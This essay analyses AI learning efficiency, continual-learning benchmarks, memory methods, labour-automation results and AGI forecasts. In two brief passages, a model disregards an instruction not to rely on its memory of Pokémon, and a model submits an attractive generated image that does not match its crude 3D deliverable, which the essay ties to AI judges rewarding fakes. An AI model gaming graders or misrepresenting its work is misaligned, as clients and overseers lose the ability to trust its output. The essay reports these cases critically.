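A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. Fifty hours at 30 miles an hour is 1,500 miles. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, which is 180,000 times as far.

This ratio is less informative than it seems, because the cars could already drive when they began carrying passengers, and most of those miles didn't help them learn. A better count would include test drives with a person at the wheel, practice in simulation, and only the taxi miles that engineers used to improve the system.

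Waymo's cars and new teenage drivers also differ in skill. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the company's own finding that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over those 270 million miles. A newly licensed teenager is considerably more dangerous than the average driver.

In November 2026, though, several Waymo cars entered a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. A new driver has probably never practised for a police roadblock, but she stops at one because she understands what the police are there to do.

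A car could handle road closures badly and still have an excellent crash rate, because closures make up so few of the miles it drives. People sometimes drive into closures too, and we can't say that Waymo's cars are worse at this without knowing how often people do it. But the incident shows that even after hundreds of millions of miles, the cars can still fail in a situation that common sense would handle.

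### Sharing the cost among skills

All three ratios count the machine's whole training toward one skill. That is reasonable for AlphaStar, which could only play StarCraft II, but it overstates the experience a language model needs per skill, because pretraining also helps with every later task. If 75 trillion words supported 10,000 skills equally, each skill would account for 7.5 billion words, or 75 childhoods' worth.

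But a child's 100 million words also help with everything she learns later. Dividing each total by the number of skills it supports narrows the gap only to the extent that the model has more skills than the person. By some ways of counting, a model may well have a hundred times as many, but it would still have used thousands of times as many words per skill.

It is more useful to ask how much experience a trained model needs to learn its next skill. With in-context learning, a few examples are sometimes enough. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every level. Results are weaker in less tidy settings, such as the simulated bank's customer service tasks, where Claude Sonnet 5 still failed about 60% of the time when it had notes from earlier corrections. Both models were trained on vastly more text than any person has read, so pretraining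 doesn't guarantee that a model will learn its next skill quickly.

### Less data or less computation

A learner can use more computation to learn from less data. Reading one textbook ten times takes ten times as much computing as reading it once, but no more text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how much data extra computation can replace. They gave models a fixed 200 million tokens and set no limit on computing. Repeating the text and enlarging the model eventually made the results worse, because the model began to memorise. They avoided this by penalising large weights about 30 times more strongly than usual, and by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that, with enough computing, this approach could match a standard method that had 5.17 times as much data.

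A fivefold gain in data efficiency is useful to a company that is running out of text. It is small compared with the gap between how much language a child hears and how much text a language model trains on, although that gap doesn't directly measure how efficiently each learns, because the model uses most of the extra text to learn things the child doesn't know.

Small networks trained from scratch on ARC puzzles need far less training data. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes a network with only seven million weights and no pretraining on text. It learned from a small set of puzzles, expanded by rotating them and swapping their colours, and solved 45% of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of those in ARC-AGI-2. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) started with random weights for every puzzle and trained the network on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes.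 This method solved 20% of an evaluation set.

These results show that neural networks don't always need huge amounts of data. They are much weaker evidence about general intelligence, because the designers knew what the puzzles would be like. For instance, Liao and Gu built in the assumption that the colours are interchangeable. Chollet would count this assumption as a prior, and it wouldn't help a system learn a different skill, such as driving.

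Patel and Han measured what has reduced the computing needed for ordinary pretraining. They took a published training method and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models with different combinations of the two. Better text reduced the computing needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44.

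Much of the larger gain came from better training data. People collected more text from the internet and got better at filtering out text that taught models little. Better data lets a model learn a skill with less training, but it doesn't make the model better at learning from the same text. The experiment used small models and fairly easy questions, and Patel and Han think that selecting text carefully may matter less for large models. If developers filter too strictly, they have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower quality.

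### The fall in pretraining loss since early 2026

The newest evidence on pretraining comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well the company's pretrained models predict text they haven't seen, measured by log-perplexity. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, averaged over all the tokens in the text.

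GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The differences are easier to see as probabilities. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, while 0.91 means 40% and 0.76 means 47%.

The evaluation organisation METR calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate but takes less than eight months at the new one.

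This could mean that models have become much better at learning from data, but we can't tell from the published chart, which plots loss against time. Measuring data efficiency would require plotting loss against the amount of text, and measuring computational efficiency would require plotting it against the amount of computing. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the plot against computing. On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and then two years of research and a lot of unused computing power took effect at once. If so, the steep fall in loss is partly catching up, and may not last.

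The measurements also have problems. OpenAI gave all 13 models the same test, drawn from its own code, so extra training on code would lower the loss without making a model a better learner in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that there was little test data.

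Loss also doesn't cover everything a model learns. On OpenAI's chart, it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Mowshowitz attributes most of the company's progress in those years to later training and reasoning. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published a similar curve for his company, and it also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, where a model learns much of what it knows about solving problems and writing code.

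Pretraining is clearly improving quickly. Whether models now need less experience is a separate question, and the published curves can't answer it.

### When experience is scarce

If data and computation were always plentiful, the main drawback of inefficient learning would be its expense. Nobody thinks less of human intelligence because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it, so it seems inconsistent to reject a finished model because its initial training was wasteful. Chollet's formula lowers a model's score for inefficient training, but an employer has little reason to care how efficiently the model was trained.

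For many skills, however, experience is bound to be scarce. Psychotherapists keep their sessions private, so there are few recordings to learn from. Each hospital ward has its own routines, which may change within months. A system can't practise on a thousand real emergencies, and a simulation includes only the emergencies its designers thought of. A learner that needs a thousand examples will never acquire such skills, however much computing power it has.

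Inefficient learning counts against general intelligence when it persists after initial training. A general learner has to cope with things nobody prepared it for, and these usually have the fewest examples to learn from. An extra trillion tokens of pretraining would be well worth it if the model could then learn to work in a new hospital ward in a week. If it still needed a thousand shifts, the ward would probably have changed before it finished learning.

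## What models can and cannot learn on their own from raw experience

A learner that needs only a few examples may still need somebody to choose them and grade its attempts. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks animals show that learning is possible without this help. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, he says a squirrel can always get into a bird feeder, whatever obstacles people add.

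A squirrel that learns to raid a bird feeder meets four conditions. It learns from whatever it encounters in its garden, not from curated data. Nobody designed a reward for the task, although evolution gave the squirrel hunger. Nobody taught it the steps, and it still remembers how to raid the feeder a week later.

Few human skills meet all four conditions, and nursing certainly doesn't. So a system that fails one isn't necessarily less general than a person, but we can use the failure to identify what kind of help it needs and compare that with the help a person needs for the same skill. Some failures are unrelated to learning, such as when the system can't see well enough or lacks a tool or permission to use it.

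### A workplace over several months

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel thinks this misses the point, because it isn't worth building a training process for how one lab prepares its slides and then another for the lab's next small task. A new employee would pick up both from a few corrections.

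*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of learning in six fields. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more reward for using fewer. Halfway through, the tables' names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

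Each system does the tasks once with memory of earlier tasks and once without it. Its gain is the difference in average reward divided by the gap between its score without memory and the maximum score. For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. Among the spring 2026 models tested, the best gain across all six fields was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context. It improved clearly at forecasting sales but hardly at all at poker or at working in an unfamiliar codebase.

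*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is closer to real jobs. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments. In one sequence, the agent works for a chip team that uses an old design. It finds out which later bug fixes matter, measures a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks the chip's security, and writes a notice for customers. The agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next, and it keeps its notes from one sequence to another. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding harness, completed 42.2% of the 600 assignments. With feedback after a failure and a second try, it completed 47.7%, and it finished 28 of the 120 sequences.

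These scores are low partly because an agent that fails the first assignment fails all five. Without feedback, Opus 5 passed 79% of the first assignments and between 62% and 80% of the ones it reached at each later stage. An agent also has to satisfy every item on a checklist that averages about 27 items, so even rare errors add up. The exam doesn't measure how much the notes helped. The researchers say measuring that would require comparing these agents with ones whose notes are reset before each sequence.

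In both benchmarks, experts chose the material and decided what counted as success, so neither meets the first two conditions. The skills had to last for dozens or hundreds of tasks, but not for months. In a real office, the lack of a ready-made reward may be the hardest part, since nobody writes a 27-item checklist for each piece of work. A new employee may have to notice that a colleague has quietly redone her spreadsheet. If an agent can't notice this because it lacks access to the colleague's files, the problem is permissions rather than its ability to learn.

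### A long video game

The best models no longer do worse than children at Pokémon, though they did when Todd wrote about them in early 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, and Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 has done so too. A person takes about 25 hours to finish the game and can learn the map by walking around it.

The blogger qingze tried to repeat the first part of Anthropic's result. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a harness that gave Fable 5 only screenshots, the game's buttons and its own notes. Fable 5 played a Chinese-language version of the game and won the first of eight badges after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40.

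Judging by the logs, much of this seems to have come from memory. At turn 78, the model's notes included a plan to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop, 141 turns before it received the parcel in the game. The model also read Chinese place names on the screen and wrote the English ones in its notes. Its instructions were not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games. The same model seemed to remember Pokémon Crystal in less detail, and it spent 763 turns in that game without getting past an early route.

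This was one run of each game, and some AI models can finish Crystal. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"* reports that the older Gemini 3 Pro finished it with all 16 badges, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won only four.

Fable 5 also learned some things by playing. After bumping into a ledge in FireRed, it found the gap and noted that ledges can be crossed only downward. The note survived dozens of summaries of its history, and ledges never held it up again in that game. So it mainly failed the third condition, because guides to the game had in effect taught it many of the steps, though many children use guides too. qingze plans to test the model on a map that it can't have memorised.

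EfficientZero, a much older program, learns without anyone selecting its data or showing it the moves. According to Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, it would probably beat a human beginner at an unfamiliar Atari game if both had two hours to practise. It learns by playing dozens of imagined games for each step of the real one, and the skill stays in its weights. But it depends on a reward that somebody built, the game's score.

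### Crafts and physical skills

Someone who wants to fix a dripping tap can watch a video, try the repair and go back to the part she misunderstood. A model may have trouble taking in or understanding the video before it can learn from it. Patel says that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, enough to fill many models' contexts. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott reported that the best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically plausible.

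That result is more than a year old, but models still have trouble with hands. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), a newsletter from New York University's Center for Data Science, describes a study of videos of stroke patients in rehabilitation and says that even sophisticated models can struggle to describe how a hand moves and handles objects. These are mostly failures of perception, since a system that can't see how a hand holds a wrench can't copy the grip, however good it is at learning. Software is easier to learn because a model can read the manual, run the program and see the error messages as text.

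Patel argues that robotics is mainly a learning problem. People can do useful work with today's robots by remote control after very little practice, so the hardware must be good enough. Without a system that learns as people do, developers have to gather experience of picking up dishes and folding laundry in a great many homes. If Patel is right, robots fail the first condition. But the human operator also supplies eyesight and common sense, so the argument doesn't show that learning is the only thing missing.

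Some robots can adjust after training. NYU CDS describes work by Ying Wang and colleagues on a world model, which predicts the result of a robot's action. The model can adapt while the robot is planning, for example when an object turns out to be lighter than expected. Nobody has to build a reward for this, because the model can compare its prediction with what happens. This is still closer to adjusting a skill than to acquiring one.

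EfficientZero learned a model of the Atari games it played and then planned with it, so Sutton goes too far when he says in the Sequoia Capital interview that no AI system has done this with its world. Javed's narrower claim, that no system has done it with abstractions it discovered itself, is more plausible.

### Businesses and psychotherapy

Reinforcement learning works best when a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same problem from the same starting point. Patel calls fields that allow this "grindable". Programming is grindable because a developer can copy the code for every attempt. With online shopping, it's easy to check whether the right item was ordered, but the task is harder to practise because Amazon would block a thousand bots that tried the same checkout. Developers can build imitation websites instead, but that currently takes a lot of work.

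Nobody can rerun a month at a café, so if the owner raises her prices and sales fall, she can't be sure whether the cause was the prices, the weather or the new café across the street. She learns from a handful of such episodes and from talking to customers. Profit is a ready-made reward, but it arrives late and doesn't show which of several hundred decisions produced it.

Current systems are much better at parts of learning from raw experience than at the whole process. On the sales forecasting task in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 65.1% in Anthropic's coding harness, but the researchers had designed the task so that each forecast got a clear result. Todd wrote in early 2026 that models were worse than almost anyone at some things, including running a vending machine while somebody tries to scam them. That failure may have more to do with judging people than with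 learning.

A trainee psychotherapist who sees clients for months and discusses them with a supervisor gradually learns that one client jokes to avoid a subject, while another is just funny. Recorded sessions are scarce, and a model can add its own only if the client and the clinic let it keep them. Even with permission, success would be hard to judge, because a client who stops coming may have recovered or given up on therapy. The trainee also gets help, so she doesn't meet the third condition, but she needs only a few dozen clients and some conversations to improve. A benchmark for this skill would be hard to build for the same reasons that the skill is hard to train.

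### Ways to keep what a model has learned

The simplest way to keep experience is to leave it in the context. A model can learn a lot from a single page there, but long contexts need a great deal of memory. Patel estimates that Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, needs 320 kilobytes per token of context, so a million tokens would take 320 gigabytes. The model's weights can store only about 0.075 bits per token of training text, about 35 million times less. Patel thinks this difference helps explain why models learn so much faster from their context than from training.

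Compaction saves space but loses whatever the summary leaves out. A harness can also save notes, or skill files that contain a procedure or a short program. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) tests skill files with five series of 100 tasks. It compares an agent that can revise its files after each task with one that does every task independently. With retrieval, the harness searches a larger store and puts only the most relevant entries into the context. This fails if the search misses the right entry.

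*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 essay, roughly estimates how long an agent could keep taking notes before it runs out of room for them. The agent has a context of a million tokens and leaves half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes about each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it writes only 1,000 tokens a day in total, filling that half takes 500 days. Longer documents stay on disk until the agent needs them. By the time the space runs out, a newer model may be able to shorten the notes or may have a longer context.

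Notes can also preserve mistakes. In one of qingze's earlier experiments, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" and relied on this note for more than 1,800 turns, even though the screen showed otherwise. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep early, incorrect beliefs after feedback had shown they were wrong. Special memory systems didn't solve this. With GPT-5.4, keeping the history in the context produced a 20.1% gain. A retrieval system gained 20.2%, while a system that maintained a "playbook" of lessons gained 8.6% and cost more than three times as much.

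### Catastrophic forgetting

Updating the weights takes up no space in the context, but it can erase what the model learned earlier. A tiny model might predict how many tablets a patient needs by adding two weights, the first applying to every patient and the second only to patients with kidney disease. On one ward, every patient has kidney disease and needs two tablets, so training sets both weights to 1. On the next ward, nobody has kidney disease and everyone needs three tablets. Training there raises the first weight to 3 but leaves the second at 1, because it doesn't apply to these patients. When the model returns to the first ward, it predicts 3 + 1 = 4 tablets instead of 2.

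Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have known about it since 1989. The model had enough capacity for both wards, since weights of 3 and −1 would be right on both. Training on a mixture of patients from the two wards would have found those weights. This remedy, called replay, requires keeping the old data, which for a language model is an enormous amount of text. Other methods discourage changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, or freeze the old weights and add new ones.

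Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues described a more recent approach, sparse memory updates, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They gave a model a large bank of memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model's score on a set of older general-knowledge questions then fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they trained all the weights on the same facts.

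In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, which keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units so that it always has fresh ones to learn with. The best-known experiments with this method show that a network can keep learning new tasks, which is not quite the same as remembering the old ones.

### Training a model on its own experience

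Even if a model could avoid forgetting, it would still need something to train on. ARC competitors used test-time training on grid puzzles in 2024, but the method can also use ordinary text, for example by having a system practise predicting the next words of the document it is given. The *Continual Learning Exam* counts test-time training as a contribution to continual learning only if the system keeps the useful changes.

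A model can also write its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write out what followed from it and train on the result. They used reinforcement learning to favour material that later helped the model answer questions without the passage. The model then answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. When it trained on many passages in turn, though, it began to forget the earlier ones.

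*Nested Learning* (Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) addresses forgetting by updating different parts of a network at different speeds. Some parts adapt to the current text while others change slowly, so that recent input can't overwrite everything the network has learned. The researchers tested this on language models small by current standards.

Patel is hopeful about on-policy self-distillation, which uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher has the whole record of some work, such as a week's worth, in its context, and the student doesn't. The student attempts a task, and training moves its prediction for each token toward the teacher's. If the teacher gives a 90% chance that a form goes to the pharmacy and the student gives 20%, training raises the student's probability. The method needs no automatic checker and gives feedback on every token instead of one score at the end.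 But the student can learn only what the teacher worked out, including its mistakes.

He also suggests a more speculative method, which he calls dreaming, where a model would build a simulation of its workplace and practise there. Sutton and Javed approve of learning in simulations that an agent builds for itself, because the agent can correct them when the real world turns out differently. They object to simulations built by engineers, which improve only when a person notices an error.

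In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues published a method for a model to edit its own weights directly. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes the main experiment, in which a model with 27 billion weights compared its completed mathematics answers with ones that ran out of tokens. It found an internal pattern that separated the two and weakened it. Its accuracy on 490 new problems then rose by 6.6 percentage points, or about 32 more correct answers. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) reports another test, in which a model repaired a deliberately damaged version of itself. Downes thinks people may come to see the work as a turning point. However, the mathematics result looks more like breaking a bad habit than learning a subject, and it fails the second condition because the model needed graded answers to find the problem.

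Some commercial products already learn from use. Cursor, which makes programming software, has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and the company updates the model's weights based on which suggestions people accept. Patel says the model handles more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. Javed accepts this as continual learning but calls it very inefficient. He would like to teach his own copy something specific without competing with 100,000 other users. Current methods need far more data than one person's sessions provide, though a human assistant might be able to learn from the same sessions.

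Opinions differ on how hard the remaining problem is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks continual learning may be easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026. The October exam results don't appear to show such a solution, although the exam tested only models with fixed weights.

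### Whether notes count as learning

When the interviewer from Sequoia Capital pointed out that chatbots store memories about her and learn from their context, Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." He thinks no training could prepare a system for the whole world, because the world is so much more complex than any mind, so the system has to keep learning about whichever part of the world it is in. This is a strong argument for learning after release, but it doesn't show that the learning has to be in the weights, because notes can also describe the part of the world an agent is in.

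Patel argues more directly against notes as a way to learn. He imagines a student who tries a saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong and passes the notes to another beginner. However many students do this, he argues, none of them will learn to play. This is convincing for skills that people can't put into words, but less so for the routines of a hospital ward, many of which would fit on a sheet of paper. Recognising macrophages is somewhere in between. A written description would help a little, and an agent could also save labelled pictures and look back at them.

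Patel also thinks people understand more because they forget most of the details and keep a few general lessons. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly suggests that learning in context mostly recombines ideas a model already has, while changing the weights could create new ones. Even if this is right, recombination can achieve a lot, as the mathematical proofs of 2026 show.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues instead that long contexts and good notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It says a company's agent can look up what it needs to know about how the company works, and becomes more intelligent whenever the developer releases a new model. The essay adds that if releases came every hour instead of every couple of months, this would be no different in practice from continual learning. But if each hourly release were trained on the previous hour's lessons,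 the model would be learning through weight updates, so the comparison wouldn't show that notes are enough.

If we judge learning only by behaviour, we can measure whether notes work. Asawa and colleagues' systems did better on new questions because of their experience with earlier ones, and it would be odd not to call that learning. But they achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. The researchers didn't test any system that updates its weights, so these results don't show whether one would have done better.

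Patel and Sutton's argument is stronger for skills that take practice than for jobs that depend mostly on facts and procedures. Javed mentions people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk at all. They learn to walk again by watching their feet, but this takes two or three years of practice, even though the instructions are short.

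## What each view predicts about work, timelines and safety tests

The three views differ on which jobs AI will be able to do next. On the coverage view, AI should improve field by field, starting where companies can buy good training data and check results automatically, so software would come early and wedding planning late. Progress within a field would be fairly steady, but success in one field would be a poor guide to success in the next.

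The learning view predicts that models will do poorly at any work nobody has prepared them for, even while their scores rise elsewhere. This would continue until researchers found a much better way for models to learn from their own experience. AI would then improve quickly in nearly every field, because the same advance would help with all of them.

On the emergence view, training in one field should increasingly help in others. A model trained on architecture and accountancy would already be somewhat better at planning weddings, and each new field would need less training than the last.

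A rising average score is compatible with all three views. To tell them apart, we need to know which kinds of work improved and how much preparation went into each.

### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on Upwork. Each project has a client's brief, the files the freelancer started with, and the finished work. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers keep all but ten projects private so that developers can't train models on them.

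An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three human judges compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects where most of the judges say yes.

| Results published | Model or agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
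| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

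Part of the rise came from a better setup. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The Center says this helped, but its results don't show how much of the rise came from this rather than from the newer models.

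The rise looks less abrupt if we count failures per success. The best agent failed 39 times for every success in October 2025, about 5.3 times in July and about 1.4 times in November. Its odds of success grew about sevenfold in roughly the first eight months, or about 2.7-fold per four months, and then nearly fourfold in the next four months. So far, this looks more like faster growth than the sudden jump the learning view predicts.

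### Which view the rise favours

Some details fit the coverage view. In 2025 most of the successes were in audio, images, writing and code for charts, which models could already do fairly well. In July, the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that take people longer. In minutes, models could finish some digital art or programming projects that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled professional. Anthropic also advertises Fable 5.2's ability to design 3D objects and make animations, which are both common on the index. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company trained the model for this kind of work.

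Other details fit the emergence view. Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 on every test for which Anthropic published both scores, including tests of robotics, scientific research and reading charts. On each test, it closed between 12% and 52% of the gap between Fable 5.1's score and 100%. Such broad gains could come from skills that transfer between fields. They could also come from a company working on all those fields at once, as Epoch AI's "contingent" explanation of the general factor in benchmark scores would predict.

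The work on the index is also hard to check automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores for older models matched those of human judges. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture from an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see that the two didn't match. A developer who trained a model against an AI judge like this one would partly be training it to produce attractive fakes. So the gains probably didn't come only from training on similar work that was checked automatically, though developers can also pay people to grade such work.

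The index hardly tests the learning view. Every project comes with a complete brief, and an agent never works for the same client twice. Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring, project management and other work that involves dealing with a client or a team. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude that the tasks are so self-contained that high scores wouldn't mean AI could do whole jobs. Someone who holds the learning view can accept the 41.3% result and still expect the agent to make the same mistakes in its third month as in its first.

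Epoch AI's tests on its own work are closer to an ordinary job, because the models have to find out for themselves what the task requires. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the requirements on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two newer versions in the title, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI is one small organisation judging its own kind of work, but its results suggest that a model can match a professional on two fifths of freelance projects and not yet be good enough to replace a colleague.

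Mazeika and colleagues suggest that AI may differ from earlier automation. When electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, those people retrained, and the calculators couldn't do their new jobs. They think an AI that could do all of today's remote work, and hadn't merely practised for the test, would probably have enough general skill to learn the new jobs too. This is close to the emergence view. Outsiders can't easily check whether an AI has merely practised for the test.

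### What a breakdown by type of project would show

Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% could mean that it succeeds at about that rate in every field, or that it scores 80% in half of the fields and under 3% in the rest. The uneven result would favour the coverage view, especially if developers had bought the most training data for the strong fields. If scores in neglected fields had risen almost as much as in the others, that would favour the emergence view.

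The 240 projects fall into 23 categories, so an average category has only about ten. With a true success rate of 41%, a score based on ten projects would typically be off by about 16 percentage points by chance alone. A better test would sort the categories into two large groups by how much developers had trained for them, then compare the groups across several models. Only the developers know enough to do the sorting well.

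To test the learning view, researchers would have to change the projects. They could give an agent ten commissions in a row from one client with unusual tastes, along with the client's comments on each. They could then check whether the agent needs fewer corrections by the tenth, as a good freelancer would.

### Forecasts of AGI

People who share a view of general intelligence can disagree widely about when it will arrive. One sceptical forecast from 2025 put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 0.1%. It was based on the learning view, on the grounds that models needed far more experience than people and that many skills offer too little data or change too quickly for models to learn them.

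François Chollet defines intelligence by learning too, but he expected AGI in the early 2030s. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after GPT-6 Astra did very well on his foundation's games, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his date closer. The definition alone doesn't imply that AGI is far away, because the disagreement is about how hard it is to build an efficient learner.

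The sceptical forecast rested partly on the claim that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any field, which is no longer true. Its argument about scarce data and changing conditions still has some force, but a probability below one in a thousand leaves little room for error in its premises. If the events of 2026 were ten times as likely in a world that gets AGI by 2032 as in one that doesn't, someone who initially gave AGI by 2032 a 0.1% chance should have raised that to about 1%.

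Forecasts based on the coverage view depend heavily on how much the definition of AGI requires. Suppose it requires AI to master 50 occupations, and AI has a 95% chance of mastering each one by 2035. If the chances are independent, as an extreme version of the coverage view would suggest, the chance of mastering all 50 is about 8%. If a single advance in learning would let AI master all of them, the chance is close to 95%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the odds for each occupation and still expect AGI decades apart.

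### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then said, "AGI has arrived."

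Neither man gave a definition, but OpenAI's charter supplies one for Brockman. It requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which places it in the coverage view. On the evidence available, Astra doesn't meet it. Astra scored 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, well short of half, and the index requires only matching professionals, not outperforming them. EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. OpenAI instead highlighted Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The best evidence for the claim therefore came from a test built on the learning view, and the test's creators declined to call the model AGI.

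The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, replied the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called the model impressive and was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had recommended for years. He thought the key question was how robust this ability was. He expected the model to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

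Marcus also challenged OpenAI to try Astra on ten tasks from a bet he had made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, including when to laugh, and summarise it accurately
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies without making anything up
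- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn any mathematical proof written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

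As far as Marcus knew in September, no AI had succeeded at any of them. That now seems too pessimistic about at least two. Astra learned unfamiliar games faster than most people, though the games were all of one small type. It also put OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move, into a form a computer could check.

The bet mostly reflects the coverage view, since it counts skills and sets a pass mark, but its video game task tests learning. Like some of the other lists, the bet requires more than an ordinary adult can do.

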